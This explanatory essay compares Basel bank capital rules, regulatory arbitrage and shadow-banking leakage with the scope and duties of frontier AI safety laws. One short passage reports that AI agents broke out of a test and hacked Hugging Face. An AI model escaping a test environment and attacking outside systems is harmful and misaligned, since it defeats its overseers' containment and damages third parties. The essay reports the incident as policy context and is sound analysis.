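# Basel bank capital rules as a common floor, the leak into shadow banking, and the lessons for AI safety rules

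## Bank capital, shadow banking and AI safety floors: the basic terms

Bank capital rules limit how much of its lending a bank can fund with borrowed money. Countries once set these limits separately. In 1988 the central banks of the Group of Ten, a club of rich economies, agreed on a common minimum called the Basel Accord. They did so partly to stop any country's banks from winning business by holding less capital than their rivals. The Accord covered only banks, and it measured some of their risks better than others. Over the following decades, risk moved to places where the rules required less capital: legal entities off the banks' balance sheets, lenders without a bank licence, and branches abroad.

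Governments are now writing minimum safety rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Supporters hope the rules will stop competitors from undercutting one another on safety. Like bank capital rules, these rules have a limited scope, and AI work could move to developers, countries or uses they don't cover.

### What capital does, and why banks want less of it

A bank owes its depositors and other creditors fixed sums, and its shareholders own whatever is left. Capital is the part of the bank's funding, mainly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses before the creditors do. Take a bank with $100m of loans, $95m of deposits and $5m of capital. If borrowers default on $3m and the bank recovers nothing, the shareholders have $2m left and the depositors lose nothing. If borrowers default on $7m, the shareholders lose everything and the bank is $2m short of what it owes. The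 bank has lent out the shareholders' money along with the deposits, so when bankers speak of "holding" capital, they don't mean keeping cash in a vault.

In good years, a bank with less capital earns a higher return on it. Suppose a bank has $100m of loans earning 5%, pays 4% on deposits and has no running costs. With $5m of capital, it earns $5m, pays depositors $3.8m and keeps $1.2m, a 24% return on the shareholders' money. With $10m of capital, it pays depositors $3.6m and keeps $1.4m, but the return falls to 14%.

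Part of this advantage is illusory, because a thinner layer of capital makes the shares riskier and shareholders should want a higher return. The economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed in 1958 that without taxes, bankruptcy costs or subsidies, the mix of debt and shares would not change a firm's overall funding cost. In practice, taxes and subsidies make debt cheaper for banks. Most tax codes let a company deduct interest but not dividends. Creditors also charge banks little for the risk they take, because of deposit insurance and the expectation that a government will rescue a large bank.

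A bank would choose less capital than is best for society because its shareholders can lose only what they invested. Further losses fall on the deposit insurer, taxpayers and the bank's other creditors, and businesses that relied on the bank lose their lender. The bank has little reason to consider these losses when it decides how to fund itself. How much capital is enough remains disputed, since a higher requirement may also make loans more expensive.

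### The capital ratio

A flat rule, say $5 of capital for every $100 of assets, would treat a government bond and a loan to a restaurant alike. The 1988 Accord used risk weights instead. A risk weight is the percentage by which a bank multiplies an asset's value to reflect its assumed riskiness, and the sum of the results is the bank's risk-weighted assets. The rule was then:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets, which must be at least 8%

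Here is the calculation for a bank with three kinds of asset. The government bonds in the last line are issued by members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

| Asset | Value | Risk weight | Risk-weighted value | Capital needed at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies | $100m | 100% | $100m | $8m |
| Home mortgages | $100m | 50% | $50m | $4m |
| OECD government bonds | $100m | 0% | $0 | $0 |
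| Total | $300m | | $150m | $12m |

The bank needs $12m of capital and may borrow the other $288m. Its capital is 4% of its total assets, so if those assets lost more than 4% of their value, the bank would be insolvent even though it met the 8% rule the day before.

The weights also influence which assets banks choose to hold. If this bank sells its company loans and buys more government bonds, its requirement drops from $12m to $4m. The rule works as intended if the bonds are that much safer, but when a weight doesn't match the actual risk, a bank can cut its requirement without becoming any safer. Rearranging an activity to reduce its regulatory burden without a matching fall in risk is called regulatory arbitrage.

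### The Basel Committee and its three accords

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, wrote the rule. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*, the Group of Ten's central bank governors founded it at the end of 1974, after the failure of the West German bank Herstatt disturbed international markets. One of its first aims was to ensure that no bank escaped supervision. It now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions.

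The Committee has no power over any bank, so its standards bind only when a country writes them into law or regulations. Members undertake to apply the standards in full to their internationally active banks, and may set stricter rules. Each standard is therefore a floor, meaning a minimum that every covered firm must meet and may exceed. Since 2012 the Committee has checked members' domestic rules against the agreed text and published its findings. This puts some pressure on a country that falls short, but the Committee cannot fine it.

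The Basel rules have had three main versions. Basel I, the 1988 Accord, was set out in the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988). It dealt almost entirely with credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to repay, and gave banks until the end of 1992 to reach the minimum. A 1996 amendment added market risk, the risk of losses from price moves, and for the first time let banks use their own models to calculate a requirement. Basel II, which the Committee issued in 2004, made the risk weights more detailed, let banks use internal estimates much more widely with their supervisors' approval, and added supervisory review and public disclosure. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Committee agreed the core of Basel III in 2010 and completed it in 2017. Basel III requires more and better capital, and adds minimum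 holdings of liquid assets. It also includes two checks on the risk weights: a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures and ignores the weights, and an "output floor", which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its requirement.

### Shadow banking, the perimeter and leakage

These rules apply to banks, which are usually defined by a licence to take deposits. A nonbank is a financial firm without such a licence, such as a fund, a finance company or an insurer. Some nonbanks do much the same work as banks. For example, a finance company might sell 30-day notes to investors and use the money to make five-year loans. Like a bank, it borrows short and lends long, and it can suffer a run if investors decline to buy new notes when the old ones fall due. But because it has no depositors, bank capital rules generally do not apply to it.

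Shadow banking is bank-like credit activity carried on outside bank regulation, often funded by short-term borrowing. Most of it is legal, and much of it is done openly. Banks themselves have taken part through conduits, which are separate legal entities that a bank sets up to hold loans or securities and that pay for them by issuing short-term debt.

The regulatory perimeter is the line between the firms and activities that a rule covers and those it does not. Leakage is the movement of a regulated activity, and its risk, across that line in response to the rule. Nonbank lending can also grow because of better software or cheap long-term savings, but that growth is not leakage because it would have happened without any capital rule. Suppose a higher requirement leads banks to lend $100m less, and nonbanks respond by lending $60m more to the same borrowers. Then 60% of the lending that banks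 cut has leaked, regardless of how fast nonbanks were already growing.

The danger from lending that leaks out of banks depends on how the new lender is funded and whether a bank still backs it. A pension fund that holds the $60m of loans with money it will not need for twenty years can withstand losses that would cause the finance company, with its 30-day notes, to fail. If a bank has promised to support the nonbank in a crisis, the bank still carries part of the risk.

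### AI safety floors and the cost of caution

An AI safety floor is a minimum level of safety work, testing or security that every covered AI developer must meet. The case for one starts from a problem much like the bank's. A developer pays the full cost of testing its model but bears only part of the harm if an untested model does damage, so it has reason to test less than would be best for society.

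Competition makes this worse. Suppose that testing a model properly and fixing the problems found takes eight weeks. A developer that does this alone releases its model eight weeks after an equally able rival and loses customers in the meantime. If a rule requires both to do it, both release eight weeks later and neither gains on the other. Both still pay for the testing and wait longer for their income, but the careful developer is no longer at a disadvantage. Economists and regulators call this a level playing field: rival firms bear the same regulatory cost, so none gains by holding itself to a lower standard. The Bank for International Settlements lists "competitive inequality" between countries among the reasons for the Basel Committee's 1988 Accord.

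Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used a version of the argument when it supported California's law on frontier AI, the term for models at the leading edge of capability. It wrote that the law would keep developers from quietly dropping their safety commitments "as competition intensifies". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes much of the law as putting into law what the major companies already claim to do, and so making competition between them fairer. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because a company that already pays for safety work gains when its rivals have to pay too. Its support is therefore better evidence that it fears being undercut than that the law protects the public.

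The argument also holds only among firms under the same rule. If a third developer outside the rule offers a model that customers like just as well, the two careful firms lose business again. The rule's perimeter therefore matters as much for AI as for banks.

### Whom the AI rules cover

Most of these rules set their perimeter by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Legislators use it as a rough proxy for capability, much as bank regulators use risk weights to approximate risk. Some rules also include a test of the developer's size.

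California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning (text reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500m in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has additional obligations.

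New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Both numbers in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) match California's, but New York adds a registration requirement. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. By mid-November, registration had opened and the attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

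The European Union's 2024 AI Act covers models trained with less compute. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, describes the Act's two tiers. Developers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10^23 FLOP have basic documentation and copyright duties. The main safety duties start at 10^25 FLOP, though the European AI Office, which supervises these models under the Act, can also assign individual smaller models to the upper tier. Neither threshold depends on revenue. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, the duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine model developers began a year later.

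Anthropic (2026) proposed its own perimeter in a framework published in June and written mainly for the US federal government. It would cover developers that build models needing more than 10^25 FLOP and that either earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research and development. The proposal has no legal force. At the federal level, CSIS found only a voluntary arrangement, created by an executive order in June 2026, under which companies can give the government early access to their models.

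| Rule | Compute threshold for the main duties | Size test | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500m | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500m | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, or designation | None | Duties in application since August 2025 |
| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10^25 | AI revenue above $500m, or research spending above $1bn | Proposal only |

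These differences determine which companies each set of rules covers. A company with $10bn of AI revenue whose largest model was trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls outside both state laws, but the EU's upper tier and Anthropic's proposal would both cover it. A start-up with $100m of revenue, $2bn of research spending and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations counts as a frontier developer in California and New York, but not a large one, so it must provide a short report on each model and notice of serious incidents. It must meet the full set of safety duties in the EU if it offers the model there, and would also have to under Anthropic's proposal because of the research test.

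According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These are outside estimates, since developers rarely publish their compute, and they are a poor guide to which developers the law covers. For example, none of the three models was Anthropic's, yet Anthropic has published a compliance framework under SB 53. Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger, because efficient methods can produce a capable model below any fixed threshold.

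### Safety duties and disclosure duties

Coverage matters less if the covered firms have little to do, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are mainly disclosure laws. A large frontier developer must write and publish a framework on how it handles catastrophic risk. Among other things, the framework must cover the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal deployment (using a model inside the company). The New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) has nearly the same list as California's law. Both laws also require the developer to follow its own framework. In New York, a first breach can cost up to $1m and later ones up to $3m, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*.

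SB 53 imposes a real obligation, but each developer decides how demanding it is. The banking equivalent would be a law under which every bank chose its own capital ratio, published it and paid a fine for falling below it. A developer may also weaken its framework or abandon a commitment, provided that it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so Anthropic's word "quietly" is accurate. This design was deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, so that later policy can draw on it.

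The EU Act comes closer to a bank-style floor. Developers in its upper tier must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. CSIS notes that the Act words these duties broadly and leaves the detail to a voluntary code of practice. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, counts Illinois as the third state with a frontier AI law. Illinois goes further than California and New York in one respect, since CSIS reports that its SB 315 requires evaluation by an outside party.

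Anthropic's proposal would require more safety work than either state law it resembles. Covered developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator and run a security programme that guards against both outsiders and insiders. The proposal lists options on the hardest question, whether a government may block a dangerous model, but does not choose one.

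California may yet move from requiring disclosure towards setting a floor. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. State officials said the episode fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the other grounds for reporting are also narrow. On November 18 *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations for state-written baseline standards, compulsory independent testing from training through to deployment, and a power to order the shutdown of a model in an emergency. These are still only recommendations,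 but Newsom has signed two narrower bills, which create a framework for independent verification organisations and a public register of AI auditors.

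## How the 1988 Basel Accord set a common minimum, and whether it levelled competition

The Basel Committee discussed capital for more than ten years before proposing a common minimum. Goodhart (2011), in *Capital adequacy and the Basel Accord of 1988*, describes the first papers the Committee's members exchanged, in 1974 and 1975. Their national rules had little in common. Continental European countries tended to require risk-weighted ratios, while the "Anglo-Saxon" members had no formal ratio. Members also disagreed about subordinated debt, which is repaid only after a failed bank's other creditors. Germany did not count it as capital, but Luxembourg allowed it up to 50%. The Committee did not try to decide which practice was best. Pressure for a single rule came later from the United States, after its largest banks had nearly failed.

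### The debt crisis and the American complaint

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not refinance its debts and would stop repaying principal. Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela were soon in difficulty too. According to Rodríguez, writing in 2002 for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, the nine largest US banks' loans to the most indebted countries were almost twice the banks' capital. Loans to Mexico, Brazil and Argentina alone came to 140% of capital, so losing a little over 70% of those loans would have made the nine banks insolvent as a group.

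The Reagan administration wanted the International Monetary Fund to lend the debtors enough to keep paying the banks, and the Fund needed $8.4bn from Congress to help do it. Legislators were wary of what amounted to a rescue of big New York banks, so the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 provided the money but required banks to hold more capital in return.

The banks objected that this would handicap them against foreign rivals, especially Japanese banks, which operated with much less capital. Congress shared this worry, according to *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* (Amrein 2024), and told US regulators to encourage other major banking countries to strengthen their own banks' capital. The political scientist Thomas Oatley writes in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* that Congress went further and made higher requirements at home depend on an international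 agreement. The passage of the Act that Rodríguez quotes does not go that far. Still, by 1986 US regulators had come to believe that they could not overcome their own banks' opposition to a stricter rule unless other countries adopted one too.

### What holding less capital was worth

A bank with less capital can charge less for a loan and still satisfy its shareholders. Suppose that shareholders require 15% a year, and depositors and other lenders 5%. Here is what it costs to fund a $100m loan with $3m of capital and with $8m:

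| Capital behind the loan | Shareholders' money at 15% | Debt at 5% | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3m | $0.45m | $4.85m | $5.30m |
| $8m | $1.20m | $4.60m | $5.80m |

The bank with more capital has to charge 0.5 percentage points more, or $500,000 a year on this loan. That is a serious handicap when margins are thin, as they were in international lending in the 1980s.

The calculation assumes that both banks pay 5% for debt and have the same running costs and expected losses. It also leaves out tax. If profits are taxed at one third, the bank must earn 22.5% before tax to give shareholders the 15% they need, and the gap grows to almost 0.9 percentage points.

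The most doubtful assumption is that both sets of shareholders want a 15% return. By Modigliani and Miller's reasoning, shareholders in the bank with less capital would want more, because the same losses fall on less money. At the bank with $8m, shareholders earn ten points more than lenders, or $0.8m. If shareholders at the other bank want the same $0.8m for bearing the same risk, they need 26.7 points more than lenders on their $3m, or a return of 31.7%. Funding the loan then costs both banks the same $5.8m.

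Japanese banks probably kept their competitive advantage after the Accord. *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* (Tamura, 2005), which draws on interviews with Japanese officials, describes a government policy of letting no bank go bankrupt. Foreign rating agencies took this backing into account and rated the banks highly despite their low capital. Such a guarantee keeps debt cheap even when a bank has little capital. In that case, much of the banks' advantage came from the guarantee, which a capital rule would leave in place. Japanese banks also gained from domestic limits on deposit interest rates and on new competitors.

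### A deal between two countries

In 1984 Paul Volcker, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, proposed an international leverage ratio of 5% to the central bank governors who met in Basel, but they rejected it. The Committee went on comparing banks' capital under several definitions. In January 1986 the American regulators proposed a risk-weighted capital standard for their own banks, and the banks protested again. Frustrated with the Committee's pace, the American regulators began working with the Bank of England outside the Committee.

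Tamura sets out the Bank of England's own reasons for wanting an agreement. London was deregulating its financial markets, and the Bank wanted a common way to treat banks' growing off-balance-sheet business. It disliked the capital standard emerging in the European Community and hoped that a deal with Washington would counter it. Japanese banks were also taking business in London. Brian Quinn of the Bank and William Taylor of the Federal Reserve began negotiating in the autumn of 1986, and Britain and the United States announced their agreement in January 1987.

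The negotiators could not agree on what qualified as capital, so they divided it into two classes. Banks could count traditional forms, which were immediately available to cover losses, without limit. They could also count instruments that only one side recognised, such as certain convertible bonds favoured by the Americans, up to a cap.

American bankers were dissatisfied, and the president of the Bank of Boston complained that the deal with Britain left out Japan, which had seven of the world's ten largest banks. But the deal did cover New York and London, the two markets an international bank would find hardest to leave. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that this changed the choice facing every other government. Until then, a country could refuse a common rule and carry on as before. Now the United States was threatening to apply the deal's terms to foreign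 banks operating on its territory, so a country that refused to negotiate might have its banks held to a rule it had not helped write.

Tamura agrees that Japanese bankers saw a real danger of exclusion from both markets and felt they had to negotiate, though he relies partly on Oatley and Nabors. The United States later made the condition explicit. *Shackling Foreign Banks Is Bad Policy* (Scott 1991) refers to an American requirement that foreign banks with US branches comply with the Accord. Congress also made market access conditional in the bond market. Feldberg (1990) describes a law that barred foreign firms from becoming primary dealers in US government securities unless their home countries gave American firms equal opportunities. Governments could also set conditions on market access for AI developers.

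Rodríguez thinks that governments should never have sought a common minimum. Each country could instead have applied its own rules to every bank operating there, local or foreign, as countries do in most other industries. In this view, the Accord was a cartel of regulators that suppressed useful competition between national rules. The proposal would have protected American banks against a Japanese subsidiary in New York, but it would have done little about a Japanese bank lending to American companies from Tokyo.

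### What Japan got for joining

Japan's banks wanted to keep their cheap funding. The country's Ministry of Finance worried that the banks had too little capital and managed risk badly, and it had already tried, without much success, to make them hold more capital. Foreign pressure was therefore somewhat useful to the ministry, as long as the terms were tolerable.

The terms depended on how to treat the large stakes that Japanese banks owned in other companies. The banks recorded these shares at the price they had paid. After years of rising prices the shares were worth far more, and the banks wanted to count 70% of the unrealised gain as capital. When the Committee met in April 1987, most of the other members refused. The American and British delegates said that share prices were too volatile, and the Germans opposed any widening of the definition of capital.

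Taylor led a delegation to Japan in June. The ministry showed the visitors that the Anglo-American formula made Japanese banks look extremely weak and British banks extremely strong, with American banks in between. Yet the rating agency Moody's gave nine Japanese banks its highest grade and had downgraded many of the big American ones. This persuaded the Americans to drop their blanket opposition. But the ratings did not show that share gains were sound capital, since they partly reflected the Japanese government's promise to support its banks.

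Rising share prices made a compromise easier, because each percentage point of the gains was worth more every month. By August the Japanese bankers' association had stopped insisting on 70%. "We can't accept zero, but we are flexible," it said. Regulators from the three countries met in London on September 13 and settled on 45%. If Japanese banks had sold the shares, they would have paid 50% to 60% of the gains in tax, so 45% was close to what they would have kept.

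Meanwhile the ministry was using the talks to pressure its own banks. The banks did not know what was happening in Basel, and the ministry leaked selectively to make them expect severe terms. They raised about ten trillion yen of new equity between 1987 and 1989, but they also expanded their lending at about the same pace, so much of the new money supported new loans.

The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision published its proposals in December 1987 and the final Accord in July 1988. Banks had to reach a capital ratio of 7.25% by the end of 1990 and 8% by the end of 1992. At least half of the 8% had to be core capital, meaning shareholders' equity and published reserves. The rest could be supplementary capital, where the Committee made most of its concessions. It accepted gains on shares for Japan, perpetual debt for Britain, compulsory convertible debt for the United States, and similar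 instruments for Canada, France and Germany. It also accepted subordinated debt, up to half the amount of core capital. Amrein reports that American and British banks could not have met the standard without subordinated debt.

The Committee made another concession on banks that own each other's shares. If two banks each buy $10m of the other's new shares, both report more capital, but the pair has no more money to absorb losses. Several countries already made banks deduct such holdings from their capital. Japanese banks held many of them and American banks held some, and the Committee acknowledged the danger but left the matter to each country. It was firmer during the final consultation. The Committee's *Outcome of the consultative process on proposals for international convergence* records that it rejected changes that would have weakened the emphasis on high-quality capital or altered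 the framework's "competitive neutrality". One unnamed member still wanted to count only core capital.

The share concession tied Japanese banks' capital to the stock market. If a bank bought shares for $100m and they are now worth $300m, it can count 45% of the $200m gain, or $90m, as capital. If it also has $90m of core capital, its total is $180m, which is 8% of $2.25bn of risk-weighted assets. If the shares then fall by a third, to $200m, the counted gain halves to $45m and the bank's capital ratio drops to 6%, although none of its borrowers has missed a payment.

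Tokyo share prices collapsed in 1990, and for much of the early 1990s the Nikkei stood at less than half its peak. In July 1991 the investment bank Salomon Brothers estimated that with the Nikkei at 18,500, ten of Japan's eleven big commercial "city banks" would be below the Accord's 8% minimum capital ratio. Ito and Sasaki, in *Impacts of the Basle Capital Standard on Japanese Banks' Behavior*, found that between 1990 and 1993 banks with lower ratios tended to issue more subordinated debt and reduce their lending.

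### A shared interest, or a transfer to American banks?

The political scientist Ethan Kapstein explained the Accord as a response to a problem regulators shared. International lending meant that a bank failure in one country could damage banks elsewhere, but a regulator that raised capital requirements alone would put its own banks at a disadvantage. If regulators raised requirements together, every country's banking system would be safer.

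Oatley and Nabors think this gets the motive wrong. In their view, American politicians wanted to raise capital requirements without making their banks less competitive, and an international rule that took income from Japanese banks solved that domestic problem. Japan stood to lose and would not have agreed voluntarily, so the United States had to use its market power.

The early history of the Committee gives Kapstein some support. Its members were exchanging papers on solvency in 1974, well before the debt crisis. Amrein reports Goodhart's finding that several people sat on both the Basel Committee and the European bodies developing capital measures. Washington did not invent the risk-weighted ratio to use against Tokyo. But years of friendly exchange had produced no minimum, and the governors had refused one in 1984. After the Anglo-American announcement, the Committee agreed its proposals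 in eleven months. A shared interest in stability helps explain why regulators had a method ready, but not why they suddenly moved so fast.

The choice of 8% fits neither account well. Amrein cites work by the historian Alexis Drach showing that the Committee had considered 10% in 1985 and 9% in 1987. Goodhart thinks 8% "emerged naturally", because most banks already had ratios of between 7% and 10%. Peter Cooke, who chaired the Committee, later said that it had set the number "by the seat of the pants". Regulators whose first concern was stability would have started from the losses that banks might suffer. A minimum that most banks already met also could not take much income from them, although the Committee's analyses did show French and Japanese banks falling short.

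Japan's conduct is harder to reconcile with the claim that the United States managed to push costs onto its competitors. The ministry wanted Japanese banks to hold more capital. It had been trying to write a capital requirement into Japanese law since the early 1980s, and in 1992 it used the Accord to do so. Tamura concludes that both Japanese regulators and Japanese banks considered the 1988 terms a success. Blom (2011), in *Banking on the public*, mentions off-the-record interviews from the 1990s that also contradict the claim.

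Investors seem to have agreed with the ministry. Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, estimated that shareholders of Japanese banks gained 31.63%, and found no significant effect on shareholders of other countries' banks. If the Accord had moved income away from Japanese banks, their shares should have fallen. Quillin, who studied how Japan implemented the Accord, likewise writes that markets regarded it as a victory for Japanese banks.

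A gain of 31.63% is large enough to question. Tokyo share prices were soaring for other reasons, and a study of this kind has to separate the effect of news about the Accord from the effect of other news. Another share-price study, *The wealth effects of the risk based capital requirement* (1990), found that large, publicly traded banks lost value when the Committee announced its intentions, and that those short of capital lost most. Neither result suggests a windfall for American banks.

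Still, share prices reflect what investors expected from the final text, while Oatley and Nabors's claim is about what American politicians wanted. The United States may well have set out to weaken Japanese competition and then given up much of that effect in bargaining. The order of events fits that reading best. American and British market power brought Japan into the negotiations in 1987, and Japan's banks then got acceptable terms because of their size.

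### Whether competition became more equal

Wagster concluded that the Accord had not removed the Japanese banks' pricing advantage. Scott and Iwahara's *In Search of a Level Playing Field* (1995) compared how Japan and the United States applied the Accord and also found no significant levelling, which it attributed to differences in state support, accounting, tax and supervision.

State support alone can matter as much as capital. In the earlier calculation, one bank funded a loan with 8% capital and 92% debt. If a government guarantee lowered that bank's borrowing cost from 5% to 4.5%, it would save 0.46 percentage points on the loan. This is nearly as large as the advantage of the bank with 3% capital, and the guaranteed bank would still comply fully with the Accord.

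A bank's capital ratio also depends on accounting. Suppose a bank has $8m of capital and $100m of company loans, of which $3m will never be repaid. If a strict supervisor makes the bank write off the $3m, its ratio falls to about 5.2%. If a lenient supervisor lets it wait, it still reports 8%. According to Tamura, Japan's regulators let banks carry bad loans during the 1990s in the hope that the economy would recover, and they changed the accounting rules for shareholdings when some major banks began to miss the minimum. In 1998 Japan passed a Land Revaluation Law that increased its banks' regulatory capital. *Revisiting the Level Playing Field* (Allen and Chakraborty, 2007) treats that law as a departure from the common standard. The Committee had said in 1988 that harmonising tax was desirable but outside its competence.

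The choices that the Accord openly left to each country may have done less damage. Wagster, Kolari and Cooper (1996), in *Market Reaction to National Discretion in Implementing the Basle Accord*, studied announcements of how countries would use their discretion and found that, taken together, the announcements did not systematically favour any one country's banks. The Accord's scope also left room for national differences, because it was written for internationally active banks and did not require countries to apply it to banks that operated only at home.

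The Committee commissioned its own review ten years after the Accord. Jackson, Furfine and colleagues (1999), in *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, considered more than 130 papers and found no persuasive evidence either way on whether the Accord had significantly levelled competition. They thought other factors, including each country's accounting and cost of capital, probably mattered more to how banks competed.

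### What happened to capital levels

Jackson and colleagues found that the average capital ratio at major banks in the Group of Ten rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. It rose much more in countries that had started near or below 8% than in those with historically high ratios. The Accord therefore made some progress towards its second aim, levelling competition, in the narrow sense that banks' reported ratios became more alike, even if their costs did not.

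Banks mostly raised their ratios by adding capital rather than by lending less. The review covered 96 cases between 1989 and 1996, each being one country's banking sector in one year. Capital grew in 92% of them, and risk-weighted assets grew in 76%. Exceptions included the United States between 1989 and 1991, when banks both added capital and cut risk-weighted assets.

It is much harder to say how much of the rise the Accord caused. Investors might have demanded more capital anyway, and a common measure made it easier for them to spot weak banks. Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of regulation by comparing banks near the minimum with banks well above it. In Britain, banks close to their required level raised their ratios by 0.44 percentage points a quarter more than others did. American estimates for undercapitalised banks in the early 1990s range from two to eight points a year,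 while a Swiss study found only a very small effect. But a bank short of capital worries its investors as well as its supervisor, so all of these comparisons may partly reflect market pressure. Jackson and colleagues concluded that the Accord appears to have led weaker banks to hold more capital, at least initially, but that no study had proved it.

### Whether 8% was too low

More capital is enough only if it covers the losses banks actually suffer. There is a good case that 8% was too low for losses like those of the 1980s. The average major bank was already above 8% in 1988. Only half of the minimum had to be core capital, and the Committee itself noted that subordinated debt cannot absorb losses unless the bank is liquidated. A bank that just met the rule with $100m of company loans might have $4m of shareholders' money, which a 4% loss on the loans would use up.

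American experience supports the same conclusion. In 1981 US regulators announced minimum capital ratios of 7% for community banks and 6.5% for regional ones, but set no formal standard for the largest banks. Many American banks still failed during the decade. Those minimums applied to total assets, while the Accord's 8% applied to risk-weighted assets, so the Accord's minimum could be easier to meet. For a bank with an average risk weight of 50%, it required capital of only 4% of total assets. The comparison is rough because the two rules defined capital differently.

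The Accord also put no limit on how much a bank could lend to one group of borrowers, though such lending had nearly ruined the big American banks in 1982. A higher minimum helps only if the bank doesn't increase those loans along with its capital. A bank with capital of 5% of its assets and another 10% of its assets in loans to troubled governments can survive losing just under half of those loans. If it raises its capital to 8% and lends them nothing more, it can survive losing almost 80%. If it also raises the loans to 16% of its assets, losing half of them still makes it insolvent.

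A wave of bank failures also doesn't prove that the minimum was wrong, since supervisors may not have enforced it. Jackson and colleagues describe a study of American banks with capital ratios below 7% in 1985 and 1986. Only 12% of these banks received a substantial injection of new equity in a given year. A higher minimum would have made little difference to a bank that had already fallen below the existing one and stayed there, unless its supervisor was also willing to act.

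## How banks met the capital ratio while keeping the risk

During the 1990s, large banks became skilled at lowering their risk-weighted assets while keeping most of the risk. In their ten-year review of the Accord, Jackson and colleagues considered two ways to do this: switching to riskier assets with the same weight, and restructuring assets so that they required less capital. This kind of leakage can happen without an outside competitor, because the risk stays with the regulated bank in a form that requires little or no capital.

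### One weight for every company

The Basel Committee used only five risk weights in 1988 (0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%) and conceded that they involved "some broad-brush judgements". Every loan to a private company had a weight of 100%. A bank therefore needed $8m of capital to lend $100m, whether to the safest multinational or to a property developer close to bankruptcy.

$8m was too much capital for the loan to the multinational. In the earlier comparison of funding costs, a loan cost the bank 5.8% a year to fund with $8m of capital and 5.3% with $3m. If the multinational can sell bonds at 5.5%, a bank that matches this rate makes a small profit with $3m of capital and a loss with $8m. A bank that has to hold $8m does better to sell the loan or not make it. The developer might pay 9%, which easily covers the cost of holding $8m, though the loan may be risky enough to need $15m.

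Suppose a bank has $16m of capital and $200m of company loans, half of them safe and half risky. In a severe recession the safe loans would lose 1% and the risky ones 12%, for a total loss of $13m, and the bank would survive. Now the bank sells the safe loans and lends the proceeds to other risky companies. It still has $200m of loans at a 100% risk weight and a capital ratio of 8%, but the same recession would cost it $24m and make it insolvent.

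In a paper for the Cato Institute, Rodríguez argues that the risk categories led banks to take more risk without holding more capital, and that the weights for loans to banks outside the OECD contributed to the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. These loans had a weight of 20% if they were due within a year and 100% if they were due later. A bank lending $100m to a bank in Thailand therefore needed $1.6m of capital for a twelve-month loan and $8m for a thirteen-month one. This encouraged short loans, which foreign lenders could decline to renew when they lost confidence. The weights were probably not the main cause of the short lending, since lenders who distrust a borrower prefer short loans anyway.

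### Selling the loans and keeping the losses

David Jones, a Federal Reserve economist who contributed to the ten-year review, described the main techniques in a 2000 paper. One was "cherry-picking", or selling the safest loans and keeping the rest. The others relied on securitisation, in which a separate legal entity buys a pool of loans and pays for them by selling securities backed by the borrowers' repayments. Investors want protection against bad loans, so the bank often agrees to absorb the first losses.

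Suppose a bank has a $100m pool of loans that usually loses $1m and almost never loses more than $5m. If the bank sells the pool but promises to absorb the first $5m of losses, it will still bear all the losses in nearly every case. The 1988 Accord counted loans sold on these terms in full, so the bank would need $8m of capital. American rules in the 1990s capped the requirement at the most the bank could lose, which is $5m in this example.

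A bank could reduce its capital requirement much further if the separate entity made the loans itself, a technique Jones called "remote origination". Because the bank had sold no loans, its promise counted as an ordinary $5m guarantee and needed capital of 8% of that amount, or $0.4m. The requirement fell by 95%, although the borrowers and the likely losses were the same.

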